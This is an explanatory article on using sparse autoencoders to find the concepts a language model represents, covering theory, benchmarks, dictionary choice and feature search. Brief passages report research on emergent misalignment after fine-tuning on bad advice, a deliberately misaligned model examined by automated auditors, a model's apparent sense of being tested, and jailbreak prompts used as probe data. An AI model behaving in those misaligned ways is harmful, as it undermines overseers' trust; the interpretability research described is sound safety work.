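# Finding the concepts and topics a model represents with sparse autoencoders

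## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. As the language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, and the autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few components chosen from thousands or millions. Many of these components respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or citations in scientific papers. The current wave of this work began in 2023, and one of its main uses is to find out which concepts a model represents.

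### Activations and neurons

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector, which is an ordered list of up to a few thousand numbers. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. It depends on the earlier text as well as on the token, so "bank" has one activation after "river" and another after "savings". Treating the numbers as coordinates makes each activation a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. Activations contain the model's information about the text, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that they are opaque to a human reader "as lists of raw numbers".

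Each entry in the list is the output of one neuron, and reading the entries one at a time often doesn't show which concepts the model is representing. A neuron sometimes responds to a single concept, such as dogs or French, but more often it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

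The residual stream is the main channel through a language model, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back. There is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could apply an arbitrary linear transformation to the whole space of such a representation, undo it in the weights that come next, and get a model that behaves identically even though its individual coordinates are all different.

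### Concepts as directions, and too many of them

The method rests on two hypotheses about how models store information. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The headline's vector would be the sum of directions for tennis, each player, a decisive victory and a handful of other concepts. The many other concepts the model can represent, such as cats and algebraic geometry, would contribute nothing.

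Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all concepts are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, two language models arrange the days of the week on a circle. Many cases support the weak version, but Lee and colleagues complain that it is too loose to refute. They also describe a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read the board from its activations with a linear classifier, which was 62 to 75 percent accurate at telling black stones from white and 99 percent accurate at telling "my" stones from "yours". The model did represent the board linearly, but through a concept the researchers had not thought of first.

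The second hypothesis, superposition, is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) notes that a language model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*. Using these directions causes interference, where a concept that is present makes concepts with nearby directions look slightly present too. If only a few concepts are present at a time, the interference stays small enough to tolerate or filter out.

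Elhage and colleagues observed this in a toy network that had to represent five quantities in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a perpendicular axis each and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved a result for larger networks in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If at most *k* out of *m* concepts are present at once, a number of neurons proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough to store all *m* and read each one off with a weighted sum. For a fixed *k*, *m* can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The theorem doesn't show whether real models use this capacity, but Liu and colleagues analysed four families of open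 language models and found strong superposition in them.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because a model that represents more concepts than it has neurons must use some neurons for several concepts. But it is not the only possible explanation. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the example involves no superposition.

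The most direct recent challenge is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. It argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons of an early image model. Fixing ordinary problems in the architecture made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons inside language models are sparse and that short descriptions fit them. If these findings hold up, they greatly weaken the argument that autoencoders are needed because neurons are too hard to interpret. They weaken it less for the residual stream, which has no natural neurons to use instead and is where many of the best-known dictionaries come from.

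### Encoder, decoder and loss

If both hypotheses are roughly right, the task is to find a large set of directions such that every activation is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. Such a set is called a dictionary, and a sparse autoencoder can learn one with little compute.

It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes one number for each feature in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(E x + b)

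E is a grid of weights with one row per feature. Multiplying a row by *x*, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a score for how far *x* points the way that row points. The term b raises or lowers the score, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. So a feature is either silent, with the value zero, or it fires with some positive strength. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from these numbers alone:

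x̂ = D z + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies every direction by its feature's value, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector c that is the same for every token. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a very large number of activations (eight billion, for Bricken and colleagues) to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … )

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for every unit of feature value. Without a penalty like this, the autoencoder could use any number of features for each token, and with more features than dimensions it could reconstruct every activation from meaningless directions. The network could still reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by making all the values tiny and the directions correspondingly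 long. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

The L1 penalty has two drawbacks. It pulls every value towards zero, including those of features that ought to fire strongly, and it controls the number of firing features only indirectly, through trial and error with λ. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, at OpenAI, removed it and put a rule into the encoder instead:

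z = TopK(E x + b)

TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The researcher picks *k*, and the loss is only the squared error. A later variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero when its score is below that threshold. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU for its open dictionaries.

The loss in each of these versions has no term for meaning, and the autoencoder gets no labels for concepts such as tennis. Researchers hope that directions which can rebuild activations a few at a time will also be ones a person can understand, but they may not be. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with *k* = 1 could rebuild activations perfectly by having a direction for each one, but would be completely uninteresting.

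Peng and colleagues proved that if activations are sparse sums of concept directions, in sufficiently varied combinations, then no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity fits them exactly, and any smaller dictionary that fits must use at least twice as many entries for some texts. In their experiments on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, about 70 percent of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 entries.

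### A worked example

An example with three directions in two dimensions illustrates all of this. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use three colours spaced evenly around a circle, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.866) and blue at (−0.5, −0.866). Let the activation be x = (0.9, 0.1). To keep the arithmetic short, we set the encoder's rows equal to the three directions and omit the constants b and c.

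The red score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The green score is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.866 = −0.363, and the blue score is −0.537. ReLU sets both negative scores to zero, so the sparse code is (0.9, 0, 0). TopK with *k* = 1 gives the same code. The decoder returns 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0), which differs from the activation by (0, 0.1). The squared error is 0.01, a little over 1 percent of the activation's squared length of 0.82.

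Other codes are possible, and the L1 loss chooses among them. With λ = 0.2 the competition looks like this:

| Code (red, green, blue) | Reconstruction | Squared error | L1 penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| (0.958, 0.115, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| (1.458, 0.615, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 |

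The code with the lowest loss is (0.8, 0, 0). It is less accurate than (0.9, 0, 0), and this is the shrinkage that TopK avoids. Adding a little green would make the reconstruction perfect, but at this λ it would increase the sparsity penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. The bottom row shows why sparsity is needed. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three values leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and infinitely many codes fit the activation equally well. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with paint colours. In this scheme, a dark red and a medium salmon have exactly the same vector. Allowing at most two colours at a time removes the ambiguity, but the code can then no longer represent salmon, which needs all three.

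### Three dictionaries from 2024

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) is the standard historical example of sparse autoencoders at scale. It trained three L1 autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In all three, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, which is about one in a hundred thousand for the largest dictionary. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations, so up to 35 percent of the variation between activations was lost.

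Many features never fired. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not fire over a sample of ten million tokens. About 2 percent of the features in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features, or about 12 million. Most of this was due to a problem with training. Gao and colleagues initialized each encoder row as a copy of its feature's direction and added a loss term that reactivates dead features. In their dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4, only 7 percent were dead. That left about 15 million live features, more than in the Anthropic dictionary of twice the size. Even so, when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the reconstructions, its predictions fell to the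 level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Newer dictionaries are not always larger. The open dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues trained for Google's Gemma 3 models have from about 16,000 to a million features, with 10 to 150 active per token.

### Features, concepts and labels

Saying that a dictionary "contains a legal feature" conflates a feature, a concept and a label. A feature is a unit of the autoencoder, and it consists only of a direction and a number for each token. A concept is a property of text that a person can state and check for, such as mentioning a court case, and it exists independently of any language model. A label is a guess that the feature's number tracks the concept.

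The label given to a feature is a guess, and often a poor one. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 label the first five features of one dictionary, then predict from each label alone how strongly the feature would fire on other text. They scored each label by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A label about the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no label. A label can also be too broad even when it correctly describes every case in which a feature fires. One feature in the same study fires only on apostrophes, but it skips many of them, including those in "we'll" and "don't", which are each covered by a different feature.

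Papers use the word "feature" differently, so readers have to check what each author means by it. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text alone, which makes it a concept in the sense just given. McDougall and colleagues call the autoencoder's units "latents" to distinguish them from the features that a model is supposed to contain.

A researcher who wants to know which concepts a model represents starts with a dictionary of features and a body of text, but no list of concepts to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe concepts as outputs of this search, whereas in detection or steering they are inputs, and argue that discovery is where sparse autoencoders have the advantage. The autoencoder supplies only numbers and directions, so the researcher has to find the features worth examining, propose a concept for each, and treat that label as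 a hypothesis about when the feature will fire on new text.

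## Choosing the method, the layer and the dictionary

The choice of method depends first on whether the researcher already knows which concept to look for. If so, a probe is usually better than a sparse autoencoder. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a concept is present. Training one takes little compute and only a few dozen texts that contain the concept and a few dozen that don't, and the result is often very accurate. But researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, so a sparse autoencoder is more useful for finding out which concepts a model represents.

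### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues use this distinction in their position paper to explain why some studies found sparse autoencoders disappointing and others found them valuable. The disappointing studies used features to detect or steer a concept the researchers had already picked. One of the successful studies looked for whatever makes people click on news headlines, and another looked for whatever a model represents after writing the first line of a rhyming couplet.

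This is partly because a reconstruction carries less information than the original activation, which puts a detector built on features at a disadvantage to a probe on the activation itself. Unreliable features are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Suppose a feature labelled "protests" fires on only half of the headlines about protests. It would be a poor detector, but it could still lead a researcher to the idea that headlines about protests get more clicks. The researcher could then mark which headlines are about protests, by hand or with a language model, and test the idea without using the feature. This test can rule out wrong ideas, but it can't recover a concept that no feature pointed to.

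Peng and colleagues made their distinction after the results were known, and they concede that better methods may yet make autoencoders competitive on known concepts. How far to trust the distinction depends on why the autoencoders performed worse.

### Probing on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on each text and took the activation at the last token, which can reflect the whole text. They trained five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on the raw activations. The autoencoder probe instead used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. They scored each classifier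 by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task as a practitioner would, by its score on validation data, and then reported that method's score on fresh test data. Reporting the best of many autoencoder probes would have overstated how well they work. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, this procedure selected an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without autoencoder probes as an option.

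The researchers had expected autoencoder features to help when data were poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, flipped up to half of the labels, and changed the kind of text between training and testing. On average, autoencoder probes didn't help in any of these conditions. In one failure, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase.

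An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the highest values in the same way, autoencoder probes won on 19.6 percent of tasks, up from 2.2 percent. That share fell to 8.7 percent once they also gave the raw-activation probes a good way to combine tokens.

One exception involves a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On those disputed sentences, a single feature that fires on ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than probes trained on the original labels did. The autoencoder learned this feature without labels, so mistakes in the labels did not affect what it learned. But the feature's overall accuracy was about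 the same as the probes', so it must have done worse on the other sentences.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests both detection and steering. Its 500 concepts come from the published labels of features in Gemma Scope, a set of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, so each concept has a feature that should match it. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it and others that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, and it is zero if any rating is zero.

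| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. It detected concepts better than every other method tested.

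The two feature rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the failure at detection came from bad labels, and Wu and colleagues themselves partly blame the labels. But counting words did almost as well, at 0.914, so the texts were evidently easy to tell apart by vocabulary. A score above 0.9 on them is therefore weak evidence that a feature tracks a meaning.

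Choosing features with labelled texts improved detection but slightly lowered steering scores. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing features that respond to the input text from features that make particular words more likely in the output. Few features do both. To find features that affect the output, they turned each one up while the model read the neutral words "In my experience," and checked whether the words associated with the feature became more likely. Keeping only features that passed a strict version of this test raised the steering score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546. That is close to the 0.602 that Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but only about half of the 1.075 for prompting. The comparison favours the filtered features, because their average excludes every concept whose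 feature failed the test, while the other methods' averages cover all 500 concepts.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled features using the tags that people put on their own posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. This shows that the dictionaries contain features that steer well, but someone with a particular concept in mind may not find one for it.

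### DeepMind's decision and the dispute over it

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) explained why in a LessWrong post, which also reports their experiment on detecting prompts with harmful intent. They trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on almost as many from different datasets, with different jailbreaks (wordings meant to trick a model into complying). A linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new data. The best single autoencoder feature did worse. Combinations of five or more features nearly matched the probe on familiar data but, contrary to the team's prediction, lost more accuracy on the new data.

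The team wrote that this alone would not have changed their plans, and that they were also influenced by known flaws in the dictionaries and by other groups' negative results, including those of Kantamneni and Wu. They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where autoencoders beat other methods. The team still recommended autoencoders for exploring puzzling model behaviour, and had used features to discover formatting differences that revealed which prompts in their own data were harmful. Two of the team, McDougall and Conmy, led the author list of Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

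Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe restricted to a few of its features might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. Marks therefore saw the poor probing result as evidence against the idea that classifiers do better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not as evidence against autoencoders. A DeepMind coauthor replied that it would have been fine for the autoencoder probe to do slightly worse, but a clear gap suggests that the dictionary lacks the right concept, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

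Marks seems right that losing to a probe doesn't show that a dictionary is incomplete, since the probe has access to everything the features were built from. The DeepMind reply is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to find one feature that matches a concept they chose. Another commenter suggested that the model might have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but not identical. A feature for that concept would lose to a probe on a benchmark built around the human definition, even though it would be what a researcher studying the model wants to find.

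Marks also described a case that Peng and colleagues' division doesn't cover, in which the researcher knows the concept but has no data that isolate it. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may be relying on gender. A researcher can find the features for gender and remove them without any biographies labelled by gender. Marks expects this kind of use to be more valuable than discovering things nobody anticipated, but admits that deleting gendered words also works well here. Another participant doubted that suitable data would often be impossible to create.

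### Asking a language model instead

Language models can also read the texts directly. In Wu and colleagues' test, a prompted language model detected concepts almost as well as the best probe, without access to any activations. It is less clear whether autoencoders or prompting works better for finding unknown concepts. Peng and colleagues cite HypotheSAEs, an autoencoder-based method that produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model. But in the discussion of DeepMind's post, one participant was unsure whether autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals and no expensive training.

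If the question is about the texts, it makes sense to try a language model first. If it is about the model that reads them, another language model may miss the answer, because the model being studied can represent something that isn't in the texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the activations suggested that the model had mistaken an English-speaking user for a Russian speaker on weak evidence. The investigation led to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses.

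They found this with a natural language autoencoder, which replaces the dictionary with English. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a short written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the descriptions recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance. The method isn't limited to a fixed list of features and needs no separate labelling step. Automated auditors given these descriptions were also better than baselines at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

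The descriptions are sometimes false. Given a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for broad themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation without being true of it. For example, an activation described as the model's belief that it is being tested may only encode that the prompt looks artificial. Experiments that make prompts more realistic would not distinguish the two, because they would change both in the same way.

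Training doesn't reward sparse autoencoders for truth either. But a feature produces a number for every token, so a researcher can check its label against new text and count how often it fires in a large collection of texts. Written descriptions are probably more convenient for studying a few puzzling conversations, and features for surveying many texts.

### Which layer

Most dictionaries cover a single layer, so the choice of layer affects which concepts you can find. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each model, features tended to fire on the words their directions stood for. In the last third, they tended to promote words the model was about to write. Features in between scored low on both measures, perhaps because the measures are based on individual words and would miss a feature for something more abstract.

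Concepts that depend on a whole passage are often easiest to detect near the middle layers of a model. Kantamneni and colleagues got their best results from ordinary probes at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, and the DeepMind team found that the same layer was the most reliable for detecting harmful intent. Both results come from the same model, so researchers using a different one should compare several layers.

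Even neighbouring layers can differ a lot in how well features capture a concept. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B chooses a language when it translates. Copying one activation from a prompt that asked for English into a prompt that asked for another language made the model switch to English, and the effect jumped between layers 15 and 16. The 50 top-ranked features could rebuild 80 percent of the direction responsible at layer 13, but only 48 percent at layer 15 and 54 percent at layer 16, where the effect jumped. At layer 17 the share was 76 percent. Someone who looked only at layer 15 could easily underestimate how strongly the model represents the switch to English.

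### Tokens, whole texts and training data

Token position also matters. Jørgensen and Hansen give the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". A language model reads from left to right, so its activation at "bar" is identical in both, and the difference in meaning can only appear at later tokens.

For questions about whole texts, a researcher can instead use a dictionary trained on sentence embeddings, each of which is a single vector that a model produces for an entire passage. Researchers have used these dictionaries to find concepts such as economic inequality in headlines and postal reform in speeches to the US Congress. They are useful for learning what a collection of texts is about, but they describe the embedding model, which is usually not the chat model that a safety researcher wants to understand. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, instead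 average the chat model's own activations over a whole turn of conversation.

A dictionary's training text should resemble the text under study. DeepMind trained its original dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 on the chat model's activations, but these were computed on general pretraining text rather than conversations. When the team continued training on the model's real chat responses, the best single feature for detecting harmful intent improved significantly, though it still did worse than the linear probe. Training from scratch instead was no better. Adding the harmful prompts to the training text made no clear difference, so matching the general kind of text seems to be enough.

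### Open dictionaries

Few researchers need to train a dictionary themselves. Gemma Scope covers the Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features. Many of these features have labels on Neuronpedia, a website for looking up features and the passages on which they fire. Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 models, Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope, released in 2026, covers models from Alibaba.

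These dictionaries differ greatly in how well they rebuild activations. Qian and Scherrer measured this at the last token of their prompts, using a fidelity score equal to 1 minus the relative error (the length of the error divided by the length of the activation). The right-hand column shows the approximate share of the activation's squared length that is lost, which is the square of the relative error.

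| Dictionary | Model tested | Fidelity across layers | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.90–0.96 | 0.2–1% |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.45–0.73 | 7–30% |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26–0.55 | 20–55% |

The Llama reconstructions were so poor that Qian and Scherrer could not run one of their feature experiments on that model. The figures come from a single token position in a few kinds of prompt, and the same dictionaries may do better elsewhere. But a search through features will miss anything the reconstruction loses, so it is worth measuring the reconstruction error on one's own texts before choosing a dictionary.

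### Dictionary size and feature splitting

A larger dictionary can split a feature from a smaller one into several narrower features, as well as adding new concepts. This is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Splitting happens because the loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features. If the dictionary has room, a direction for one particular way of mentioning San Francisco can reconstruct the activations for those mentions better than a general direction can.

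The number of features for a concept therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Eleven features for San Francisco don't show that Claude had eleven concepts of the city, or that San Francisco was more important to it than a city with two features. Splitting also means that someone who stopped at the first matching feature and used it to count mentions of San Francisco could miss many of them, even if that feature never fired by mistake.

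The same problem affects steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting only the features with the highest statistical scores does not give the best steering. Features close in direction to a probe for the same concept tended to steer about equally well, which suggests also selecting features related to a split feature.

Most of the features in Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's small dictionaries reappeared in every larger one rather than splitting. For detection, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes did about equally well with dictionaries of very different sizes, and improved more when the dictionary allowed more features to fire per token. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the number of features allowed to fire per token made little difference for steering.

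A small dictionary is a good starting point for an overview, because it has fewer features to read and a broad concept is more likely to have a single feature. A larger dictionary is better for finding distinctions within a concept, and a rare concept may have a feature only in the larger one. When several sizes are available for the same layer, running the same texts through two of them shows which features in the smaller dictionary split into several in the larger one.

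## Finding candidate features

Even a small dictionary has too many features to read one by one, so researchers first narrow it to a shortlist of perhaps five to a hundred candidates. The method depends on whether they start with one example of a concept, two groups of texts, or a model behaviour they want to explain. Some features will make the shortlist by chance because there are so many to choose from. The labels that make the list quick to read may also be wrong.

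### Reading a random sample

The simplest method is to draw alive features at random and read the passages that activate each one most strongly. This gives a fair picture of the dictionary as a whole, whereas the other methods select features that are unusual in some way. Templeton and colleagues used random samples to check that their best-looking features were not rare exceptions. They compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found that labels predicted the features' activations significantly better than the neurons'. For another random sample, from their smallest dictionary, they found the neuron in earlier layers that correlated most strongly with each feature. That correlation was 0.3 or less for 82 percent of the features, so most features were not copies of neurons that someone could have read directly.

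Reading features at random is close to useless for finding a particular concept. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has 12 million alive features, and eleven of them are for San Francisco. Someone who read 100 features at random would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of seeing one of those eleven.

### Starting from a prompt

A researcher with a concept in mind can write a sentence that contains it, run the model, and list the features that fire most strongly on one token. This was the main method that Templeton and colleagues used. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", their top five features were for:

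- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- the word "bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu

All five are reasonable descriptions of the same token, and a researcher can't tell from one prompt which of them to care about. The list is often less helpful, because the strongest features respond to punctuation, grammar or single words unrelated to the concept.

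Researchers can narrow the candidates by writing several prompts that share the concept and as little else as possible, then keeping only the features that fire on all of them. They can then rule out features that also fire on prompts without the concept. Templeton and colleagues found this second step especially important for images. Their features responded to images even though the dictionary was trained only on text, and some fired on almost any picture. After the team removed the features that fired on a picture of Taylor Swift, the top feature for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the one for the bridge, followed by two for San Francisco.

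Requiring a feature to fire on every prompt can remove all the features for a concept. If the dictionary has split the concept into several narrow features, each will probably miss at least one prompt.

### Ranking by contrast sets

With dozens or hundreds of texts, it is better to rank features than to filter them. The researcher collects one set of texts with the concept and one without, and scores every feature by how differently it behaves on the two. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this with texts that contain step-by-step reasoning and texts that don't. They first reduced each text to one number per feature, the feature's highest value on any token, so that long texts would count for little more than short ones. Then they calculated Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

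d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / s

s = √[ ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts in the two sets, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the feature's values within each set. The pooled standard deviation, s, combines s₁ and s₂, so d is the difference in means in units of the feature's typical variation between texts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Ma and colleagues kept the 100 features with the highest d.

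To see why the division matters, suppose that someone is looking for a feature for apologies and has five texts with an apology and five without. Two features give these values:

| Feature | Texts with an apology | Texts without | Difference in means | s | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 0, 0, 16, 4 | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 7.35 | 0.82 |
| B | 3, 4, 2, 3, 3 | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.71 | 2.83 |

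For feature B, the squared distances from the mean add up to 2 in each set. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 0.5 in both, so the pooled variance is also 0.5, s is √0.5 = 0.71, and d is 2 / 0.71 = 2.83. Feature A has three times the difference in means but a much lower d, because it misses two of the apologies and fires strongly on a text without one.

Cohen's d also tends to underrate split features, which each fire on only some examples of a concept. If each set has 100 texts, and a feature fires with a value of 10 on ten of the apologies and on nothing else, its d is only 0.47 even though it has no false positives. Its AUC is 0.55, barely better than guessing. A third score, the ratio between how often the feature fires in the two sets, would put it at the top of the list. Ma and colleagues reached the same conclusions with all three scores, but the ratio is probably worth checking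 as well when a concept is expected to be split.

The usual problem with contrast sets is that the two sets differ in more than the concept. Step-by-step reasoning is full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", which are rarer in direct answers, so a feature for the word "wait" could score very well even if it has nothing to do with reasoning. When Ma and colleagues took a few of the words that most strongly activate a candidate and inserted them into texts without reasoning, many of their candidates fired.

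One way to avoid differences in wording is to keep the texts the same and change the model. OpenAI researchers did this to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to give bad advice and ranked two million features by how much their activations had changed. The features whose activations increased most included several for misaligned personas. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that those whose activations decreased most included several for helpful assistants. Both groups had a causal effect on the model's behaviour, so the bottom of a ranking can be as informative as the top.

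### Features for known and unknown names

Language models sometimes invent facts about unfamiliar people and things. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that separate the names a model recognises from the names it doesn't, and this well-designed contrast led to one of the more useful finds so far.

Researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had two Gemma 2 models complete facts about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between. Then they checked which sparse autoencoder features fired on the last token of each name. A feature's score for known names was the share of known names on which it fired minus the share of unknown names on which it fired. Its score for unknown names was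 the reverse.

Ferrando and colleagues calculated these scores separately for the four types of name and ranked each feature by its lowest score. A feature for famous basketball players might score high on players, but it would score low on songs and therefore rank low. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2 percent of random tokens. Other searches could easily use both steps.

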